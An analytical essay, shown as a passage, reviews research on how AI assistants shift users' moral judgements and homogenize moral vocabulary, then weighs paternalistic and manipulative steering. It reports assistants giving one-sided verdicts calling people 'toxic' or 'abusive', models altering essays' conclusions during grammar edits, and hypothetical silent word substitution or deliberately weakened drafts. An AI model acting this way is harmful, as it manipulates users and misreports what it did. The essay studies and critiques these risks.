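An experiment from May 2023 suggests that moral opinions are no harder to change than opinions about social media, at least for an unfamiliar dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Before answering, participants read real advice that ChatGPT had given a few months earlier, which sometimes favoured pushing the stranger and sometimes opposed it. Half saw only the recommendation, and half also saw the supporting argument. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

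| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right, if advised to push | Thought pushing was right, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a very large difference, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant to think about, so they welcome any advice that gets them out of it. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because the analysis included only the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and where it came from. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably also less likely to follow it. ChatGPT now recognises the trolley problem and, according to Krügel and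 colleagues, no longer takes a side. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that users will follow an assistant on moral questions only when its reasons are good.

Krügel and colleagues asked for one judgement, immediately after the advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured participants' judgements two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot. They first had 53 young people in Hong Kong use a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

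When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

Some of the change in ratings might have happened without persuasion. Someone who gives an unusually low rating will tend to give a higher one the next time. The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, so this drift towards the average would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations do not settle this on their own, because they included acts with both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out this explanation, but with only 26 people in the strict comparison,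 the size of the effect is very uncertain.

It seems safer to call these results changes of opinion about particular acts than "changes in moral values", as Teng and colleagues describe them, because participants rated the same acts they had discussed. Someone who now thinks worse of the manager may simply have learned to consider the colleagues he passed over.

### Changing a moral inclination

To try to measure something more general, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two assistants on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One argued from deontological principles, according to which some acts, such as killing an innocent person, violate a duty even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarian principles, according to which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

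Lyu and colleagues measured people's inclinations with process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to moral psychology in 2013. Counting how often people approve of harming one person to help many would not show whether they care about the many or just don't much mind harming the one. Process dissociation therefore uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten of the study's dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to be worth it, so both principles condemn it. For instance, one dilemma might be whether to torture a man to stop a deadly bomb, and its partner whether to torture him to stop a prank.

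The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When she does not, she rejects the act because it is harmful with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

P(reject | harm not worth it) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

P(reject | harm does more good) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting one from the other gives *U*, the utilitarian inclination. Dividing the second probability by 1 − *U* gives *D*, the deontological inclination.

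If Anna rejects all ten of the harms that are not worth it and five of the ten that would do more good, her *U* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and her *D* is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If Ben rejects five of each, his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.5. They approve of equally many harms that would do more good, but Anna approves of none of the harms that aren't worth it, while Ben approves of half of them. *D* can't be calculated for someone who gives the utilitarian answer to every dilemma, because *U* is then 1 and *D* would be zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people from their two studies.

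In Study 1, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two assistants, assigned at random, and judged it again. They exchanged about 50 messages with the assistant on average. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas once more without help. The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, so some are negative.

| Assistant argued from | Inclination | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
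|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each assistant strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

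Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian shift lasted better, because only the deontological shift faded by a statistically significant amount. The table gives little support for this. The scores fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16, and one drop can be statistically significant and the other not even when the difference between them isn't significant.

The two groups in Study 1 moved in different directions. Practice or boredom should have affected both equally, so the comparison between them is informative. But no group judged the dilemmas repeatedly without an assistant, so the study cannot show how far either group would have moved without one.

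In Study 2, Lyu and colleagues added a control group, assigning 274 Americans to the duty assistant, the consequence assistant or no assistant. Compared with the control group, people with the duty assistant had a stronger deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (d = −0.75). People with the consequence assistant had a stronger utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67), but their deontological inclination did not differ significantly.

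### From dilemmas to policies

All participants in Study 2 then considered 11 policies that their local government might introduce. These included free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. They used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The assistants had not discussed any of the policies.

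Lyu and colleagues looked for indirect effects on the answers. They estimated how much the duty assistant had raised people's deontological inclination and how strongly that inclination went with opposition to a policy, then multiplied the two. The indirect effects were negative and significant for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for willingness to vote for each of the 11. The largest was −0.52 points, for agreement with free choice on abortion. The consequence assistant had no significant indirect effect through utilitarian inclination on any of them.

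One change turned people against both gun control and the death penalty, which is odd because the two policies tend to have different supporters. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people who are anxious not to do wrong will see voting for a change as riskier than leaving things alone. That may be right, but the study presented every policy as new, so its results can't show whether participants disliked change or disliked these particular policies. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants about introducing the death penalty and the other half about abolishing it.

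An indirect effect is also limited evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not people's inclinations. People who reject harm in dilemmas may differ in many other ways from people who accept it, such as in religion, and some of those differences could explain their views on abortion. An indirect effect through one inclination also does not show that people who used the duty assistant disliked the policies more overall. The evidence that the assistants changed answers to moral dilemmas is therefore much better than the evidence that they changed political opinions.

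Even the effect on dilemmas may be less general than the word "inclination" suggests. Participants in Study 1 judged the same 20 dilemmas three times, and some may have remembered two weeks later what they had decided with the assistant. New dilemmas at the end would have better tested whether participants had adopted a principle or 20 separate conclusions.

Both assistants argued for one side throughout, as the researchers had designed them to. The results therefore show what a developer could probably do, at least for a few weeks, by building an assistant to favour one moral theory. They are not reliable estimates of how much commercial assistants change their users' morality. An ordinary assistant might present both sides or ask what the user thinks, and its effect could be much smaller, although people use ordinary assistants for years rather than for one session.

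### Changing a concept

None of these experiments shows that an assistant changed a moral concept. Someone who stops approving of killing one person to save five can keep the same concept of killing, counting the same acts as killings but giving that fact more weight. Lyu and colleagues did not measure vocabulary, so it is unknown whether people who had talked to the duty assistant began to speak more of duties and rights. The assistants differed in their arguments, their recommendations and presumably their wording, so the results don't show how much the wording contributed.

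*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a more relevant experiment. People looked at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it increased their own bias. The algorithm therefore changed how people sorted things, which is at least part of having a concept. But it was not a conversational assistant, and the experiment used borderline cases in which people had little reason to trust their first impression. A father would probably be less willing to change his view of what counts as chaste.

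*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of wording more directly, using factual claims. It reports 2,400 judgements of claims that a model had rewritten in different styles, such as emotional or authoritative. The style affected how often people accepted false claims (*p* = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on their answers to true ones. However, participants judged whether the claims were accurate, not whether anyone had acted well.

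No published experiment seems to have kept an assistant's facts and arguments the same, varied only its moral term, and measured how people then described or judged a case. In case C, for example, an assistant might call the manager's remarks "harassment" or only "unwelcome comments". The research on words suggests the woman could pick up whichever expression it used. But nobody appears to have tested whether she would then judge his next remark differently, or recognise the same behaviour when it happened to a colleague.

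## Whether assistants make moral vocabulary more uniform

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of words, concepts or judgements across people or communities. An assistant could cause it while changing each user very little. If it moves a million people slightly towards the same word, each person keeps most of her old habits, but the group's vocabulary becomes less varied.

### Words, concepts and judgements

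Four communities might each use a different word for conduct they disapprove of in young people: "shameful", "dishonourable", "indecent" or "inappropriate". These words have different implications. Someone who has done something shameful ought to feel bad about it. Dishonourable conduct damages a person's standing, and often her family's. Indecent conduct usually involves sex or the body, and inappropriate conduct may only be wrong for the occasion.

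If all four communities switched to "inappropriate", one of them might still treat the conduct as a stain on the family, so a shared word need not mean a shared concept. The communities might instead keep their four words but come to apply them to the same acts and draw the same conclusions, so that the words differed only in sound. Judgements can also converge while words and concepts stay different. For instance, all four might decide that unmarried couples who live together do nothing wrong, and keep their old words and concepts for other things.

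Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, divide the subject differently, into language, perspective and reasoning. Perspective includes people's values, so it covers most moral judgements, but there is no separate category for concepts. This makes it easy to draw conclusions about thought from evidence about wording. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, warns that a model can use a wide vocabulary while conveying much the same meaning throughout. He argues that nobody can usefully measure diversity without first saying which differences matter, and to whom. In a simple count of moral words, for example, "shameful" and "disgraceful" are as different as "shameful" and "indecent".

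### Variety within and between communities

Suppose the four communities are the same size and each always uses its own word. If an assistant rewrites 40% of all uses as "inappropriate", nothing changes in the community that already used that word.

One way to measure the effect is Shannon entropy, which is higher when people's usage is spread more evenly over more words. If *p*ᵢ is the share of uses that go to word *i*, the entropy is

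*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The exponential of the entropy, e^*H*, is the effective number of words, which is the number of equally common words that would give the same entropy. Two words used equally often count as 2, while two words used 99% and 1% of the time count as only about 1.06.

Before the assistant arrives, each word has a quarter of the uses, so the effective number of words is 4. Afterwards, "inappropriate" has 55% and the other three have 15% each, so the effective number falls to about 3.26. But within each of the three communities that had a different word, people now use their own word 60% of the time and "inappropriate" 40%, so the effective number there rises from 1 to about 1.96.

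A researcher who studied one of those three communities would correctly conclude that the assistant had enriched that community's vocabulary, even though a study of all four together would correctly show that it had reduced variety. The communities have become more like each other, while most of them have become more varied internally. If the assistant rewrote more than half of the uses, variety within the three communities would start to fall, and at 100% everybody would use the same word.

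Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how people's own usage might change over many rounds of writing with an assistant. Let *p* be a writer's present usage, *r* the usage she prefers and *q* the assistant's usage, each a list of how often every word occurs. In each round she moves part of the way towards a mixture of what she prefers and what the assistant writes:

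new *p* = (1 − α)*p* + α[(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*]

The number α is how fast she adapts, and λ is how strongly she conforms to the assistant. As long as α is above zero, her usage settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*. If λ is 0.4 and the assistant always writes "inappropriate", the four communities end up with the same usage as in the example, except that people now choose the word themselves. So however long people use an assistant, some variety survives as long as they still give weight to their own preferences.

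The result is different if the developer keeps retraining the assistant on what people write. If the developer gives the four communities equal weight, the assistant in Thejaswi and colleagues' model settles at the average of the usages people prefer, using each word 25% of the time. With λ still at 0.4, every community uses its own word 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time.

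| Effective number of | Before | Assistant always favours "inappropriate" | Assistant retrained on all four communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words overall | 4 | 3.26 | 4 |
| Words inside each of the first three communities | 1 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
| Words inside the fourth community | 1 | 1 | 2.56 |
| Distinct communities | 4 | 1.97 | 1.56 |

The last row divides the overall number of words by the average number inside a community. (For the middle column this average is 1.66, found by averaging the four entropies and then taking the exponential.) In the final column, the communities have become harder to tell apart, but counting only the words in the whole population would not reveal this, because their overall variety is as great as ever.

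Assuming equal weights is also optimistic, because if most of the training text came from one community, the average would lie close to that community's usage. Using a mathematical model of style with simulated writers, Thejaswi and colleagues show that personalized assistants, which a developer updates partly on each user's own writing, can preserve differences between people. The model shows what could happen under certain assumptions, but it doesn't estimate λ for real people. ChatGPT also tends to pick up its users' nouns, which should help a little to preserve those differences.

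### Has writing become more uniform?

The largest study of real writing is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). It covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them from three collections that span the release of ChatGPT: stories on Reddit, local American news, and abstracts of computer science papers.

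The researchers calculated five measures of complexity for each text, such as the proportion of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then tracked how much the texts from each month differed from one another on these measures. After ChatGPT's release, the differences shrank over time in all three collections. They had already been shrinking among the abstracts, but the decline became steeper. Past levels of AI use helped predict later changes in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. This fits the idea that assistants caused the decline, but changes in who was writing and why could also have contributed.

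A controlled test by Sourati and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them, with neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or fix its grammar. Variation in complexity usually fell, and they report significant reductions of 21% to 50%. It rose in one of the 12 main comparisons, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

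Complexity is an indirect guide to vocabulary, though. If one person writes "shameful" wherever another writes "indecent", their writing could still score the same on all five measures. The study shows that people who use assistants probably write at more similar levels of complexity, but not that they choose the same words, let alone the same moral words.

The researchers also checked whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar lists for texts with similar content. In 87% of cases, the similarity between a text and its rewritten version was above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of texts and gave them an average score of 2.97 out of 3. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that models make writing styles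 more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

### Does the meaning survive?

Abdulhai and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021 and then revised after an expert commented on each one. They gave three recent models the same drafts and comments and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

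In a plot of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and nearly all went the same way, into an area that contained no human essays. The models also replaced far more words. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model instructed to correct the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. Overall, the models' revisions tended to make the essays more favourable to the technology.

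Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **Texts.** An argumentative essay has a conclusion that a model can soften or reverse. A story or an abstract often takes no side.
- **Instructions.** Sourati and colleagues asked for plain rewriting. Abdulhai and colleagues supplied an expert's criticisms, and some of their instructions were to expand or complete the essay. This can't be the whole explanation, because the meaning also shifted when the models had only to correct grammar.
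- **Models.** Sourati and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. The models in the other study were newer and may revise more freely.
- **Comparisons.** Sourati and colleagues asked how close each text stayed to its own original. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether the changes to different texts had a common direction, and how they compared with a person's changes.

The last difference may be the most important, because small changes to each text can add up to a large loss of variety. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two embeddings. If two unrelated texts have embeddings at right angles, their similarity is 0. If a model's edits turn each embedding 18 degrees towards the other, each new version scores 0.95 against its own original, but the two new versions score about 0.59 against each other. Real texts are rarely this unrelated, but even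 for them, a high score for every text does not show that the texts still differ from each other as much as they did.

The score may also be insensitive to the changes that matter morally. If an assistant replaced "unchaste" with "inappropriate" in the father's letter in case A, the daughter might notice at once, but the letter's embedding would probably move very little because nearly all of the text would be the same.

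The evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues also has weaknesses. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, and the models made the essays more formal, with 40% to 60% fewer pronouns in general revisions. Some of the apparent change in meaning in the plot may therefore be a change in style. The examples of altered conclusions are more convincing, but they don't show how often this happens.

They also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an assistant. Among people who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among those who had no assistant. People who used it only lightly, for instance to look things up, wrote essays much like those of people without one. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to the assistant, not how much people used it, and those with no strong opinion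 about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

Sourati and colleagues also found changes in a common direction, so the two studies are more alike than they look. They trained programs to predict authors' characteristics from their original texts, then ran the same programs on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. The predictions also shifted in particular directions. For example, the programs more often attributed Republican politicians' speeches to Democrats. The programs were not trained on AI-edited text, so they may have mistaken its style for a sign of party. Still, an assistant can evidently preserve what a text is about while changing what readers infer about its writer.

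### Moral judgements across languages

Writers who use assistants in different languages might stay different from one another, since a model learns each language from texts by its speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They took 13 questions from two international surveys of values, each asking how far something, such as divorce, abortion, taking bribes or the death penalty, can be justified on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o-mini the questions ten times in each language the surveys had used, and combined the answers into a profile for every country.

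The answers did vary by language, but they did not reproduce the differences between countries. Western, rich and democratic countries moved closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys. Within each of these two groups, distances stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern also depended on the subject:

- On cheating and bribery, the model condemned nearly everything in nearly every language.
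- On personal matters such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, its answers varied much less between countries than people's answers do.
- On political violence, its answers varied more than people's do.

So the model did not simply apply one morality everywhere. Some of the convergence also comes from how Vicario and colleagues built the profiles, weighting languages by how many people had taken the survey in each. Kenya's profile is therefore 86% English and could hardly have differed much from the American one. Argentina's and Mexico's profiles are both entirely Spanish, so they are identical wherever the questions were the same. Real users in these countries might get different answers if they mention where they live or write in a local variety of the language.

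These results describe a model's judgements, not its users'. Whether people in, say, Jordan would move towards the model's view of divorce depends on how often they ask about it and how much they trust the answer. The study also compares national averages, so it does not measure variety within a country. If some Jordanians adopted the model's view and others did not, opinion there might become more varied, as vocabulary did in three of the four imaginary communities.

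*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) provides evidence about users themselves by comparing Indian and American writers. Abdulhai and colleagues cite it as evidence that assistants shift people's prose towards Western norms of style. This shift makes the two groups' writing more alike, mostly by changing how the Indians write, since the Americans' writing was already closer to those norms. But people may describe a festival or a meal in a more Western style without judging how others behave there by Western standards.

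People can also converge on standards of judgement without agreeing on verdicts. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to AI. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce its results. Both criteria are reasonable, but if many reviewers have similar models write their reviews, much of a profession could change its idea of a good paper without discussing the change.

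### Has anyone measured moral words?

Sourati and colleagues come closest to testing this. They took Facebook posts by people who had also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, and counted the words that appear in a standard dictionary of moral terms. People who cared more about purity tended to use more words like "sacred" and "wholesome", though the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.21). After models had rewritten the posts, the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and the instruction. There was also a very weak link between caring about purity and avoiding words like "sin" and "defiled" (*r* = −0.06), which was no longer detectable after rewriting.

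This tests whether moral words still reveal their authors' values, not how varied those words are. If a model replaced "holy" and "hallowed" with "sacred" every time, three words would become one, but the dictionary count and the correlation would stay exactly the same. The correlation could also disappear while people's vocabulary grew, if the model scattered new moral words through everybody's posts.

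Rewriting sharply reduced swearing, which people often use to condemn. But in the essays about self-driving cars, the models' general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive language, 24% to 38% more negative language, and many more adjectives. So assistants may remove blunt condemnation and add politer evaluations. Neither team reports whether the added evaluations came from a narrower set of words.

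None of these studies measures the effective number of moral words, either within communities or between them, but some of the data needed already exist. Researchers could take the original and rewritten Facebook posts, group them by the writer's religion or region where known, and calculate the figures in the table above for words that express disapproval. They would then have to find out whether people who had lost a word had also lost the distinction it marked, which would be harder.

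### Would uniformity be bad?

The obvious drawback of a more uniform moral vocabulary is the loss of local distinctions. A community that replaces "dishonourable" with "inappropriate" may find it harder to explain why an insult to someone's grandfather is worse than a rude joke. Its members could explain the difference each time, but people often don't, and children who rarely hear the old word might never learn the distinction.

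Uniform wording also hides disagreement. The daughter in case A might dislike the word "unchaste", but she would learn from it which standard her father was applying. "Inappropriate" could mean almost anything, so she might reply to an objection he had never made.

Moral criticism could suffer too. New criticisms usually begin with a few people, and models tend to favour what is common. Rios-Sialer argues that this tendency harms minorities first, because their ways of speaking are already rare in the training data, and then everyone else, who might have learned from them. The women who settled on "sexual harassment" in the 1970s needed a term that most people did not yet use. An assistant trained on the English of the time would probably have suggested "unwelcome advances" or "flirting".

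People may give up distinctive words even when they would all prefer that others kept theirs. Thejaswi and colleagues show this for writing style, using a model. Each writer weighs the benefit of sounding clear and fluent against the loss of sounding less like herself, but ignores what other people lose when there is one fewer distinctive voice. Sensible individuals can therefore conform more than is good for the group, and in some versions of the model there is no limit to how much worse the outcome can be. The argument applies to moral words only if their variety benefits other people, which is true of some words and plainly false of others.

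Slurs are the clearest exception. If half of a town used a slur for disabled people and the other half said "disabled", the effective number of words would be 2. It would fall to 1 if the slur died out. Almost nobody should regret that loss of variety, but entropy does not account for how words affect people.

Shared words also help people understand each other. Someone who moves from one of the four communities to another could easily give offence by misjudging what "indecent" covers there. Even critics depend on shared words. Mary Wollstonecraft could accuse men of failing to be chaste because her readers already knew and respected the word. A young woman who had only heard her conduct called shameful might be glad to learn from an assistant that other people have a milder word for it. The assistant would have made her community more like the others, but it would have given her a choice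 she did not have before.

Which words an assistant spreads therefore seems to matter more than how much uniformity it produces. "Harassment" and "inappropriate" can both displace many local expressions. "Harassment" lets a woman say what is wrong with her manager's behaviour. If her assistant writes "inappropriate" instead, her manager, her colleagues and the personnel department will all accept the word, perhaps because it commits them to very little.

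## When steering a user is paternalistic or manipulative

If it matters which moral words an assistant spreads, a developer may be tempted to make it spread better ones. An assistant steers a user when its wording or advice moves her towards or away from a concept, whether or not anyone intends this. The case for steering people on purpose is simple:

1. Some evaluative concepts damage the thinking of the people who use them, or lead them to harm others.
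2. An assistant can move its users away from such a concept at little cost.
3. Anyone who can prevent harm at little cost should do so.

It would follow that developers should build assistants that steer users. None of these claims is absurd, but each applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

### Which concepts damage thinking?

"Boche", an old French slur for Germans, is a common example of a concept that damages thinking. Robert Brandom argued that using it involves inferring that people are cruel from the fact that they are German, so anyone who rejects that inference should stop using the concept. Kitsik also discusses Rachel Fraser's work on metaphors, such as a football fan's shout that "Germany is raping Brazil!" Fraser argues that, although the fan may have a good concept of rape, such metaphors make people readier to think that a victim should have fought harder and less ready to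 think that she has suffered a serious injustice.

The father in case A would be reasoning badly in this way if he inferred that his unchaste daughter must also be a liar, as some judges used to infer about unchaste women. But he may infer only that she has done wrong. In that case, a developer who objects disagrees with him about morality, and can't settle the disagreement by pointing to a faulty inference.

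### Does the assistant know better?

An assistant can easily help a user only if it or its developer knows which concept suits her situation, which is hard to learn without asking her. Kitsik quotes Robert Simpson's point that the aims of a person's inquiry change as it develops, so someone who does not consult her may lose track of what would help.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In some of them, the assistant declared that people in the user's life were "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and recommended what to do about the relationship, without encouraging the user to work out what she valued. The assistant applied these evaluative words after hearing only one side of the story.

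The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users did next. But users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. A developer that relied on these ratings could end up rewarding the assistant for confident verdicts on people it knows almost nothing about.

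Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good. They assume people have to discover their values for themselves. Someone who thinks the father's values are mistaken might not accept this as a reason to leave them alone, so the argument against steering him needs another basis.

### Authority over one's own beliefs

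Kitsik starts from Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs or understanding. A judge does this by keeping a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors tend to give them too much weight. But the definition also covers telling someone that it is ten past three when it is nine minutes past, and nobody should have to get permission for that.

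Kitsik therefore picks out a narrower practice, which she calls paternalistic cognitive engineering. It involves deliberately shaping how people form beliefs, based on assumptions about how their minds work, without consulting them and for the good of their own thinking. They must also be able to reasonably regard it as violating their sovereignty, meaning their authority to govern their own minds. Kitsik thinks they could reasonably object to anyone who exercises significant control in this way when it was possible to persuade, inform or educate them openly, even if the open method is slower and works less well.

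Suppose a doctor who favours an operation tells a patient that 99% of people survive it, and deliberately doesn't mention that 1% die. Neil Levy has argued that this kind of framing gives the patient a reason to have the operation, because he will take it as a recommendation, and a doctor's recommendation is worth something. Kitsik replies that the patient could still resent how much the doctor controlled his choice, when the doctor could have recommended the operation openly and explained why.

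Not everyone would mind, and Kitsik accepts that not minding is reasonable too. Other complaints are unreasonable. For example, someone who feels invaded whenever another person politely disputes his politics is not entitled to have people stop.

Shaping concepts can be cognitive engineering because concepts influence what people notice and infer. In case C, a developer might make the assistant write "harassment" wherever the woman wrote "flirting", expecting her to absorb the word and see her manager differently. She might well be better off, but she could reasonably ask why the assistant had not just told her that the remarks might count as harassment. Telling her so would have been consultative in Kitsik's sense, which requires explaining what a concept is meant to achieve and how, and leaving the person free to refuse it.

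Kitsik recognises that reformers who want to change a whole culture can't reason with everybody. Developers have less of an excuse for not reasoning with users, because an assistant is already talking to the person whose concept is at issue. It couldn't discuss every word, and users would soon tire of it if it tried, but few people could reasonably object if it didn't consult them about words like "mug" and "cup".

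It also matters whose aims the steering serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Steering the woman in case C towards the concept of harassment would help her pursue an end she already has, whereas steering the father away from the concept of chastity would change what he thinks is worth wanting. But even helping people pursue their own ends can be disrespectful. On the kind of view Cholbi defends in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, paternalists go wrong by substituting their own judgement for another person's about which ends to pursue or how to pursue them. The woman, for example, may have already considered a complaint and decided against it for reasons she has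 not mentioned.

### What could outweigh the objection

Kitsik calls the violation of sovereignty a *pro tanto* reason against this kind of engineering, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, jurors could reasonably resent a judge for withholding evidence from them, even though it might be unreasonable of them to think the judge should not have done it.

A developer might reply that something will shape people's concepts anyway, since an assistant has to use some word, and if nobody chooses it carefully, chance or people with worse motives will decide. Kitsik answers that besides engineering concepts secretly or doing nothing, the engineer can teach people how concepts affect their thinking and suggest better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes a related point about a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid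 bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out the door just before it closes.

Another reply is that many users would rather not be bothered with explanations. Kitsik compares this with hugging. Perhaps most people would be annoyed if someone asked permission before hugging them, but a few would feel violated if nobody asked. She suggests that when we don't know how someone would react, it may be better to ask or to do without the hug. An assistant could at least find out from users how much explanation they want.

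The more promising justification is that better thinking would benefit other people. Kitsik warns that this doesn't apply to every intervention. Almost anyone's ignorance might eventually harm somebody, but that would not justify secretly playing lectures on quantum mechanics to people while they sleep. Because the details of each project matter, Kitsik compares two imaginary campaigns.

Kitsik considers two campaigns. In the first, activists try to get rid of rape metaphors. They publish their arguments, but they also unfriend people who use the metaphors and press editors to remove them. In the second, activists want everyone to adopt Haslanger's definition of "woman". They lobby institutions to require it, dismiss objections as conservative backlash, and welcome the confusion they cause. Kitsik thinks the campaign against rape metaphors is probably justified, because the beliefs it targets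 are clearly mistaken, they hurt victims, and argument alone rarely changes them. She is less persuaded by the gender campaign, because it relies more on institutional power and because people could reasonably want to draw attention to something other than oppression, such as gender identity.

By these standards, steering people away from a slur is much easier to justify than steering them away from "unchaste". Reasonable people disagree about chastity, and the father has given no sign that he would refuse to listen to an argument.

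### From open argument to manipulation

So far the question has been whether steering is paternalistic. Whether it is also manipulative depends mainly on how the assistant goes about it. In case A, it could try to move the father away from "unchaste" in any of these ways:

- **Open argument.** It tells him why the word may be unfair to his daughter and leaves the decision to him.
- **Disclosed suggestion.** It drafts the letter without the word, tells him so, and offers to put it back.
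- **Silent substitution.** It writes the same draft but doesn't mention the change.
- **Exploitation of bias.** It offers him two drafts and deliberately writes the one with "unchaste" badly, so that he will prefer the other.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, but adds that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation covers several rival accounts. Some philosophers define it as hidden influence, and others as trickery that gives someone a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. Some count pressure, such as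 nagging or guilt trips, as manipulation.

The badly written draft is manipulative on nearly any of these accounts. It works only if the father doesn't realise what the assistant is doing, and it gets him to reject a word because of the clumsy sentences around it, which have nothing to do with whether the word is fair.

Silent substitution is harder to classify. The father asked for the word, so if the assistant leaves it out without telling him, he may falsely believe it has done what he wanted. That is a form of trickery, though he might discover it by reading the letter. In case B, the user asks for a summary without requesting any particular term, so an assistant that writes "undocumented immigrant" has not misled her about following her instructions. The substitution seems manipulative if the developer chose the term to change how she thinks about immigration and relied on her not noticing.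 If the term is just a product of training, there may be no intention behind it.

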